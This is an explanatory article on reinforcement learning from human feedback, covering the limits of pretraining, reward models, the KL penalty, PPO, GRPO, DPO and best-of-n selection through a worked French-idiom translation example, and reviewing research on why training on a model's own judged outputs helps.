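# Why human feedback is used to make AI models more accurate and more natural

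## What does a model trained only on existing text lack?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' output. Usually, a person reads two answers from a model to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones people picked. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released to the public in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of several techniques developers apply after a model's first training.

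People often credit human feedback with making models more accurate and more natural. Judging that claim requires knowing what a model learns before anyone grades its answers, and what that training leaves out.

### Prediction and imitation

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns those probabilities in pretraining. Developers assemble a very large fixed collection of text, mostly web pages along with books and reference works, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give the actual next token a higher probability. No person grades the predictions, because the collected text already contains the correct token. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it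 to the text and repeats.

A model trained to predict the next word of existing text learns to continue documents, which is different from answering someone. It does pick up knowledge along the way, since it can hardly predict the next word of a chemistry textbook without some chemistry, or of a French novel without French grammar. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been through pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. That is a reasonable guess at how a scraped web page might continue, but a poor reply to a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the general point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which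 introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. They wrote that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from helpfully doing what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap. People write example answers to requests, and developers continue the training on those, with the same next-token procedure as before but a far smaller set of text. For InstructGPT the set covered about 13,000 prompts, with answers by hired contractors. After this stage a model replies in the form of an answer. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that went through fine-tuning and then through later stages, RLHF included, completes Lambert's sentence about 2006 with Bush's name and dates in office, and stops. (The contrast is striking, but it cannot show how much of the change came from which stage.)

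Fine-tuning a model on written answers still trains it to imitate their wording, and it can learn from them only what their writers included.

### What counts as probable

Both stages reward text that is probable given the examples. This often works well enough, since most people write grammatically and much of what they write is true. But the objective doesn't directly measure truth or good style. If a false sentence is common in the collection, training rewards the model for giving it a high probability.

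Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the results "imitative falsehoods". When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that they may develop arthritis. When asked about smashing a mirror, its largest version answered that it brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also mention that GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14812 (it is 152,643). The multiplication error is a failure to learn, and better learning from the same text should make such errors rarer. But a model that matched its training text more closely would, if anything, repeat the misconception about knuckles more reliably. GPT-3 is several generations old, but this reasoning applies to any model that learns by prediction alone, because it concerns the training objective.

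Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even an error-free collection of training text would not stop a model from making errors. Their example is birthdays. If every birthday in the collection is correct, there is still no pattern connecting a name to a date, so for a person the collection never mentions, the model has learned only what a statement about a birthday looks like. One date is then about as plausible as another, and whichever the model produces will probably be wrong. A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting documents from the collection word for word, but either would make it a bad model of the language, and pretraining aims to produce a good one. Real collections also inevitably contain what Kalai and colleagues call "errors and half-truths".

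Clumsy writing gets into the training data in the same way. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) traced sentences that appear on the web in several languages and found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be. This suggests machine translation on a large scale. In languages with little text online, machine translations make up a large share of the available text. The web pages studied date from 2017 to 2020, so much of the machine translation on them is probably poor by current standards. A model pretrained on these sentences still learns them as examples of how the language is used.

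Models also produce overly literal wording, which translation scholars call translationese when the phrasing is grammatical but recognizable as a translation. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the German phrase "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen", which a model rendered as "gain more quality of life" where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". The paper attributes this wording to fine-tuning rather than to pretraining, in which models read enormous amounts of native prose, because many of the example translations that developers use for fine-tuning are themselves too literal and the model imitates them. If this is right, fine-tuning can undo some of the naturalness that a model gained in pretraining, and some kinds of existing text harm a model's wording more than others.

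Developers also exercise some judgment over the training text. They filter it, and they often train a model on books and Wikipedia articles several times because the quality is high. But these are judgments about sources, and nobody has yet judged whether the sentences the model writes are any good. The training text cannot contain those judgments because it was written before the model's sentences existed.

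### Learning from verdicts

RLHF supplies verdicts of this sort. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind that did not involve language. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. One program learned to predict their choices. Another, which controlled the robot or played the game, learned by trial and error to act in ways that the predictor scored highly. Learning from scores in this way is called reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues credit a long line of earlier work on learning from people's ratings; their own contribution was to make it practical for much more complex behaviour. The method was attractive for tasks where people can "recognize"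 good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gives the example of a backflip, which is "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Researchers later applied the method to summaries of text and then, with InstructGPT, to requests of every kind.

A stilted sentence resembles the backflip in this respect, since a native speaker hears at once that something is off but might struggle to write down the rule it breaks. It is much less clear that a factually wrong sentence is as easy to judge, so the two faults need separate names.

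### Accuracy and naturalness

Accuracy means keeping the meaning of the source in a translation, and stating what is true in an answer to a question. Naturalness means reading or sounding like something a competent native speaker would produce. Translation researchers have long distinguished the two, though not always under these names. According to *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), the American ALPAC project of 1966 assessed machine translations for "fidelity" and "intelligibility", and evaluations by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1990s used "adequacy" and "fluency". Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for marking translation errors that appears on the site of the web standards body W3C, also has separate headings for accuracy and fluency.

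Flamich and colleagues give an example of a translation that is accurate but stilted. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means that the speaker's teacher is nice, and the ending of *Lehrerin* shows that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps both details, but hardly anyone would say it. An English speaker would say "My teacher is nice", which leaves out the teacher's gender. A translator has to either omit that detail or use unnatural phrasing, and whether the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know.

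*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) documents the opposite fault. The researchers collected recipes from speakers of ten endangered languages in eastern India and had several AI models translate some of them into English. One cook's opening sentence, in a human translator's version, is "I'm going to cook star fruit and fish curry." Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "I am going to cook a dish with bamboo shoot and fish." The English is fine, but the main ingredient is wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence alone. Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood" and regard it as dangerous because the translation looks like a success.

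The two faults differ in who can detect them. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) write in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can assess fluency largely from the output alone, but needs the source as well to assess adequacy, which is a relation between the two. Somebody who knows only English can object to "my female teacher" but will not notice the bamboo shoot error.

A mistranslation can mislead readers without their noticing it. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked visitors at a language museum in Washington to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the building. In one message she says she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which describes a stretch of floor near an elevator. Some visitors saw the English version "Write letters and signs of many languages", which points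 instead to a wall where people leave words on sticky notes. The wording is a little odd, but a reader could not tell from it that the verb is wrong.

The same division appears in answers to questions. GPT-3's sentence about knuckles and arthritis reads well, so a rater who shares the misconception would have no reason to mark it down.

### The common claim

*What is RLHF?*, an explainer from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), briefly and confidently makes the usual case for human feedback. It says that "RLHF makes the ML model more accurate" and that "additional human feedback loops" significantly improve a model's performance over its initial state. Its example is translation, where a model may produce text that is technically correct but sounds unnatural. A professional first translates the passage, and the machine's version is scored against the professional's. A series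 of machine versions are then scored for quality. Further training on this basis makes the model better at natural-sounding translation.

The translation example does not support the claim about accuracy, because the first translation is already correct and the final one only sounds better. Part of the problem is how AWS uses the word "accurate". In its account of the training steps, AWS describes scoring each machine response between 0 and 1 by its similarity to a human response, with 1 as the most accurate. Accuracy defined this way is almost the same as naturalness. But people write falsehoods, so a response can resemble a person's and still be false, and a correct translation may share few words with a professional's. AWS does distinguish accuracy from naturalness when it says that an accurate model "might not appear human", but its translation example blurs the two.

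The example also conflates two procedures. In the first, developers compare the machine's output with a reference translation, which a professional has finished beforehand, and a program can do the scoring. In the second, people read the machine's output and rate its quality. Only the rating is human feedback in the sense of RLHF, and AWS itself places the comparison with human answers in the fine-tuning stage.

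The two procedures can also disagree, because a reference is only one possible translation of the source. Gain and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which leaves open whose proposal it was. If the reference translator decides it was Mohan's, a machine translation that keeps the ambiguity may score lower, even though it is more faithful to the source than the reference is. A bilingual rater who can see the source could recognize this.

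The claim therefore needs evidence for each procedure and each quality. Ratings could make translations read better without making them keep more of the meaning. And a model that moves closer to professionals' wording may not satisfy its readers.

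## How does a human judgment become a change in the model?

When a rater picks one translation over another, they provide one small fact about two pieces of text. A language model consists of billions of internal numbers, called parameters. RLHF uses such choices to adjust these numbers, in the same two steps that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and Atari games. First, one model learns to predict the raters' choices. Then another learns to produce outputs that the first model scores highly. Developers can repeat both steps with new outputs from the improved model.

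Take the French sentence "Il pleut des cordes". Word for word it means that it is raining ropes, and French speakers use it to say that it is raining hard. Suppose that a model, after supervised fine-tuning, translates it as "It is raining ropes" with probability 0.5, as "It is raining heavily" with probability 0.4 and as "It's pouring" with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and a real model could produce countless other translations, but three are few enough to check by hand.)

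### Fitting the reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. This saves time because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. They gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

Raters disagree with one another, so developers need a formula that predicts how often one output will win, and not simply which one is better. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a number r, the reward, and converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

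P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a and b have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses a is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as a's reward rises above b's. Suppose "It is raining ropes" has a reward of −1, "It is raining heavily" 0.5 and "It's pouring" 1.5. A rater would then choose "It's pouring" over "It is raining heavily" with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and over "It is raining ropes" with probability σ(2.5), or 0.92.

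Nobody sets these rewards by hand. The reward model computes them, and it is usually a language model itself. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number for the prompt and the answer together. They then train it on the comparisons to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

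"Better" here means only that the rater chose the output. If the reward model gives both outputs the same reward, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen output's reward is one point higher than the other's and rises to 1.31 if it is one point lower. Each update raises the reward of the chosen output and lowers that of the other, and the change is largest where the reward model had the order wrong. If raters choose "It's pouring" over "It is raining heavily" in 73 of every 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the reward for "It's pouring" is about one point higher. Rewards like those in the example could arise this way.

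Only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding ten to all three rewards wouldn't change any predicted preference, so a reward of 1.5 shows only that raters would tend to choose that translation over the other two, not that it is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

The reward is also a single number. A rater who rejects "It is raining ropes" may object to the meaning, since an English reader might not guess that ropes stand for heavy rain, or to the wording, but the comparison doesn't record the reason. The reward model therefore learns a combination of accuracy and naturalness, weighted as the raters weighted them, and no later step can separate the two.

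A reward model is meant to score outputs that nobody has judged, and it does this imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the raters whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other raters. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so these models predicted a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would have.

### How far to move

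Developers could now simply train the model to produce whatever gets the highest reward. They hold back because the reward model learned from a limited set of outputs and is less reliable on text unlike them, so that past some point a higher reward stops meaning a better output. The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

objective = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, which is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs y, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. E[r(y)] is the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely produced. Developers choose β, which sets how large the penalty is for moving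 away from the starting model.

In the example, the starting model has an average reward of −0.15 and pays no penalty. A policy that always wrote "It's pouring" would earn 1.5, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30. At β = 1 its objective is −0.80, which is worse than leaving the model alone. The best policy lies somewhere in between, and there is an exact formula for it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

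Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can show that this policy is the best by writing out the KL divergence in the objective and collecting terms, which gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

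At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three starting probabilities by e^(−1), e^(0.5) and e^(1.5), which are about 0.37, 1.65 and 4.48. The products are 0.184, 0.659 and 0.448. Dividing each by their sum, 1.292, gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.5 the exponents double.

| Translation | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining ropes | 0.5 | −1 | 0.142 | 0.021 |
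| It is raining heavily | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.344 |
| It's pouring | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.347 | 0.635 |

At β = 1 the most probable translation is "It is raining heavily", even though "It's pouring" has a reward one point higher. "It is raining heavily" started out four times as probable, and a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of "It's pouring" by only 2.7. At β = 0.5 the same lead multiplies them by 7.4, which is enough to make "It's pouring" the more probable of the two. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average reward from 0.63 to 1.10, but it also moves the policy further from where it started, increasing the KL divergence from 0.38 to 1.05.

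Errors in the reward model can get multiplied in the same way. Suppose the starting model also writes "It's pouring in Paris" once in a thousand times, and the reward model, whose training data included no translations with an invented city, mistakenly gives it a reward of 4. This sentence would make up about 4% of the optimal policy's output at β = 1 and 49% at β = 0.5.

A low β also reduces variety. At β = 0.1, and without the Paris sentence, the optimal policy would write "It's pouring" more than 99.9% of the time. That may be harmless for one idiom, but it is less welcome when someone asks for a list of ideas. A very high β makes little use of the raters' judgments. At β = 10, the ropes still appear in 46% of translations.

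The KL penalty did not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including one of French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

### Learning by trial

Nobody can calculate the optimum directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, so developers approach the optimum in small steps. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the policy's parameters. No rater takes part in this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

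The procedure can't work out how to improve a sentence by making it a little less like "ropes" and a little more like "heavily", since the model must choose one word or the other. What it can adjust smoothly is the probability of each choice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, reduces the methods that do this, called policy-gradient methods, to a single line. For a whole output y it amounts to:

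Δθ ∝ A(y) · ∇θ log π(y)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The term ∇θ log π(y) is the direction of change that makes y more probable. A(y), the advantage, measures how much better y scored than a baseline, such as the average for that prompt. The step makes y more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The starting model's average reward was −0.15, so "It is raining ropes" has an advantage of −0.85 and becomes less probable, while "It's pouring" has an advantage of 1.65 and becomes more probable.

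The model uses the same parameters for all its translations, so an update that makes a literal translation of "the ropes" less likely may also make the model less literal with other idioms. Developers hope for this, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The KL penalty changes the score of each output to r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The second term is zero at the start. As "It's pouring" becomes more common, its penalty grows and its score drops, while the score of "It is raining ropes" rises as it becomes rarer. At the optimum for β = 1, all three translations score 0.256, which is therefore also the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

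*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. The direction is the same, but people supply the text and the multiplier is always 1, so fine-tuning can only push the model towards its examples. With a policy gradient, the examples are the model's own outputs, and training pushes the model away from bad ones.

### What PPO and GRPO add

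A plain policy gradient is noisy because each step depends on a handful of random samples. Discarding the samples after one step is wasteful, but if developers reuse them for a second step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and several large steps in a row can wreck the model.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, limits how much the model can change per batch. It compares an output's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. Once a good output's probability has risen to 1 + ε times its original value, or a bad output's has fallen to 1 − ε times, that batch stops pushing it further. With ε = 0.2, one batch would stop raising the probability of "It's pouring" once it had gone from 0.1 to about 0.12. Implementations usually apply the limit to each token separately. The KL penalty, by contrast, concerns the total distance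 from the starting model over the whole of training.

PPO also uses a better baseline. A value model estimates, from an unfinished output, the reward that the finished version will get. The policy can then learn that a particular word lowered the expected reward, even though the reward model only scores complete answers. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so training needs more memory and computation. PPO training involves four models: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value model.

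Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

A(y) = (r(y) − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group of four contains "It is raining ropes" twice and the other two translations once each. The rewards are −1, −1, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.06, so the advantages are −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. When a reward model scores only complete outputs, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so GRPO is less precise than PPO about which word was at fault. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the change per batch and the KL penalty as a separate term.

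GRPO depends heavily on which outputs are in the group. If all four are "It is raining heavily", none is better than the others and the policy learns nothing from the reward. "It's pouring" would appear in only about a third of groups of four. Larger groups help, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 outputs per question. Those experiments were on mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO on a general-purpose model, and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising its benchmark scores.

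### Sampling again

As the policy changes, it starts to produce outputs that the raters never compared. The remedy is to collect comparisons of the new outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

*DeepSeekMath* tested an automated version. After each round, the researchers trained the reward model further on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, and made the current policy the new reference model. Replacing the reference model loosens the KL penalty, because each round penalizes only the policy's movement since the previous round. In the translation example, two full rounds at β = 1 with unchanged rewards would end at the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.5. If the reward model fails to detect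 invented cities and nobody corrects it between rounds, repeating the procedure makes the problem worse.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the optimum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

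r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is awkward because nobody can compute it. But it is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)))

The example confirms this. At the optimum for β = 1, the probability of "It's pouring" has risen from 0.1 to 0.347, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 1.244. The probability of "It is raining heavily" has risen from 0.4 to 0.511, which gives a logarithm of 0.244. The difference between the logarithms is 1, the same as the gap between the two translations' rewards. The probabilities before and after training are therefore enough to work out how strongly raters preferred one translation to the other.

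DPO uses this in reverse. It puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and adjusts it until its probabilities match the comparisons, with the same kind of loss that a reward model would have:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse)))

Each DPO update makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, and the change is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to six billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

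DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but it trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy generates no new text during training. If the policy becomes more likely to generate "It's pouring in Paris" and no pair in the set contains an invented city, nothing in the data directly counteracts the change. In reinforcement learning, the policy would at some point generate that sentence and the reward model would score it. The score might be wrong, as in the case above, but developers could see the sentence and send it to raters.

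A related weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. Suppose DPO training at β = 1 lowered the probability of "It is raining heavily" from 0.4 to 0.1 and that of "It's pouring" from 0.1 to 0.08. The loss on that pair would fall from 0.69 to 0.27, even though both good translations had become less likely and the lost probability had gone to something else. Lambert reports that in real DPO training both probabilities often fall, with the rejected output's falling further. He considers this one possible reason why methods that sample during training tend to do better. Several comparisons have found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though in his judgment the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. Online versions of DPO do generate and judge new outputs during training.

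### Choosing an answer is not training

Best-of-n selection involves no training of the language model. When a request comes in, the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Popular explanations of RLHF often describe a model producing several answers and the best one being chosen, but that description also fits best-of-n selection.

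With n = 4 and the starting probabilities from the example, a user would see "It is raining ropes" 6% of the time, "It is raining heavily" 59% of the time and "It's pouring" 34% of the time. This is close to the optimum at β = 1, so it would be hard to tell from the translations alone which method had produced them. But the model itself has not changed. Without the reward model, it would again produce "It is raining ropes" half the time, and every request requires generating and scoring four translations. Training takes a lot of computation once, but afterwards the model needs to generate only one translation per request.

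In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more, keep those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on them. The selection is the same as in best-of-n, but it happens before release, and the fine-tuning changes the model. Unlike policy gradient methods, rejection sampling doesn't use the rejected answers.

### Methods in use in 2026

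Developers now combine most of these methods. Companies publish few details about their leading models, so this account relies largely on open models and technical reports, which Lambert's book surveys up to November 2026. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first. DPO and its relatives remain in wide use, including for leading models, because they are simple, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with them. Best-of-n is also still used, and Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply more computation to a single question.

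Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, but much of it no longer relies on human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program that checks whether an answer is right can often replace the reward model. GRPO is especially popular for this work. Newer variants such as GSPO and CISPO handle the ratio between new and old probabilities differently, because GRPO's method can become unstable in very large models. Most training on human preferences still includes a KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

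Several recent models go through a further stage. Their developers use fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, such as one for coding, and then train a single final model to match the specialists on text that the final model writes. DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were all trained this way, with nine or more specialists each.

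The comparisons often come from machines too. Most of the popular datasets for DPO contain an AI model's verdicts. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers skipped the judging and took the "better" answers from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the "worse" ones from a model about a fiftieth of its size.

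## Why judge the model's own outputs instead of giving it more good examples?

It isn't obvious why developers ask people to judge a model's outputs instead of writing more good examples. A translator who writes a good English version of a French sentence gives the model a whole sentence to learn from, which is more than a rater provides by picking the better of two machine translations. Supervised fine-tuning is also simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

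People usually give five reasons for judging the model's own outputs: a model has to practise on its own mistakes, a judgment covers the whole text rather than predicting it word by word, bad answers are informative too, judging is easier than writing, and a model that only imitates can't get better than its examples. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and most hold only under particular conditions, though all of them sound plausible.

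### Practising on its own mistakes

During pretraining and fine-tuning, a model predicts each word from the words that a person wrote before it. When it writes alone, it predicts from its own words, including any wrong ones. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias. They argued that errors accumulate because one odd word puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training, which makes another odd word more likely.

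Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each word while everything before it is right, and that it never recovers once it has gone wrong. A text of 100 words will then contain about 5 wrong words on average, and a text of 200 words about 19, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong words. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that when a model trains only on a teacher's text, its total error can grow with the square of the output's length in the worst case.

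Real models seem to do much better than the worst case. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues had a model trained on Wikipedia continue openings from real articles and openings it had written itself. If errors piled up, the model's continuations of its own openings should have been worse, and the gap should have grown sharply as the openings got longer. The gap was only 1 or 2%, and it didn't grow with length. The model even wrote fairly good continuations after the researchers shuffled the words of the opening. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) disputes their conclusion, reporting that errors do accumulate and that the usual measure of next-word prediction doesn't show it.

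Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, help settle this by showing when the problem matters. They trained a German-to-English model on medical texts and tested it on other material, including film subtitles and the Koran. The model translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." About a third of its translations outside medicine were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Wang and Sennrich then trained the model on its own translations, which a program scored against a reference. The share of unrelated translations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the experiment and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical texts, where such translations were rare, quality stayed the same.

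They also found a likely mechanism. After the first few words, the original model assigned a random medical sentence about the same probability as the correct translation. Once it had started writing a warning from a medicine leaflet, it could therefore continue without returning to the source text. Current models are trained on nearly every kind of text, so fewer inputs will be this unfamiliar, though rare languages and specialist subjects may still be.

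Exposure bias is a reason to train a model on its own text, but it doesn't require a person to judge that text. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model shows what it would have written next at each point in the weaker model's text. Models such as DeepSeek V4 use this technique in their final stage of training. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses it to restore reasoning in heavily compressed models. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that such methods give better results than training on the stronger model's finished text, but that training is usually slower.

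### Scoring the whole text

Ranzato and colleagues also criticized next-word training for never evaluating the sentence as a whole. If the correct translation is "It is not raining", a model that gives too little probability to "not" is penalized for only one word out of four, even though leaving it out reverses the meaning. Training also gives no credit for "It's pouring" when the example translation is "It is raining heavily", though the two mean the same thing. A rater who reads both sentences would notice the missing "not" and accept "It's pouring" as correct.

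To address both complaints, Ranzato and colleagues let the model write a complete output and rewarded it based on BLEU or ROUGE, automatic scores that count the words and phrases an output shares with a human reference. They compared this with ordinary imitation and with a halfway method that fed the model its own words during training but still scored it word by word.

| Training method | Translation (BLEU) | News headlines (ROUGE) | Image captions (BLEU) |
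|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.74 | 13.01 | 27.8 |
| Own words fed in, scored word by word | 20.12 | 12.18 | 28.16 |
| Own words fed in, scored as a whole | 20.73 | 16.22 | 29.16 |

In translation, most of the gain came from having the model continue from its own words during training. For headlines, that step made the results slightly worse, and all of the improvement came from scoring the whole output. These results don't cleanly separate the two effects, because the method that used only the first step had another fault. It always trained the model to produce the next word of the reference, whatever the model had written so far. If the reference was "I took a long walk" and the model had already written "I took a walk", it learned to write "walk" again.

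This experiment used no human judges, and the results show the risk in that. Headline models trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, worse than the 8.16 from plain imitation, while models trained for BLEU scored 9.32. Training on whole outputs improves whatever the score measures, so it is only as useful as the score. This is a fair argument for asking people to judge outputs, since nobody has a formula for how natural a sentence sounds.

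### Learning from bad answers

Fine-tuning a model only on good answers can make bad answers more probable too. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* when they trained models only on the preferred answer in each pair and the rejected answers also became more probable. "It is raining heavily" and "It is raining ropes" begin with the same three words, so a model that learns to write the first also becomes more likely to start writing the second. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the extra probability comes from texts that resemble neither.

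DPO, which also makes rejected answers less likely, improved the models more than training on preferred answers alone on two preference datasets, with a reward model in place of human judges. The side effect Lambert describes, where preferred answers also become less likely, appeared in a small model trained on fairly similar answers. In a larger model, trained on pairs that often combined a GPT-4 answer with one from the weaker GPT-3.5, preferred answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that making an answer less likely works best when it clearly differs from the preferred one and the model is large enough to distinguish them.

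They also built artificial tasks to find out when these techniques are necessary. In one, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely wrote. Training on the model's own outputs helped, as did making bad answers less likely, and doing both worked best. In another task, the best answer was one of average length, and all the methods did about equally well. The starting model already wrote such answers often, so imitating good examples was enough.

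One mathematical reason is that imitation heavily penalizes a model for giving any of its examples a very low probability, so the model has to spread its probability over all of them. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, so a model can concentrate on a few answers that score well. This lets it move faster towards good answers that used to be rare, but makes its answers somewhat less varied.

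### The same comparisons, used in two ways

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran a more direct test. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of compared answers. In online training, it keeps writing new answers, and a preference model (a kind of reward model that compares two answers) judges them. Both methods used the same training formula. The preference model had learned from the same comparisons that the offline method used directly, so online training had no additional human input. The researchers needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so they used a larger model trained on human comparisons in place of human raters.

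Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues then checked whether better examples would close the gap. They took a model that had finished online training and won most of its comparisons, had it write pairs of new answers, and used these as the fixed set for offline training. The model trained on this set was barely better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered less than whether the starting model might have written them.

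In another test, the researchers saved every answer from an online run and replayed them offline in random order. The answers and verdicts were the same, but most of the advantage disappeared. Light shuffling did no harm. This suggests that a comparison is most useful while the model still writes answers like the ones being compared. In chat, however, the shuffled replay came close to online training. It also roughly matched online training when the researchers dropped the losing answers and had the model imitate only the winners, although the model was still imitating text that earlier versions of itself had written.

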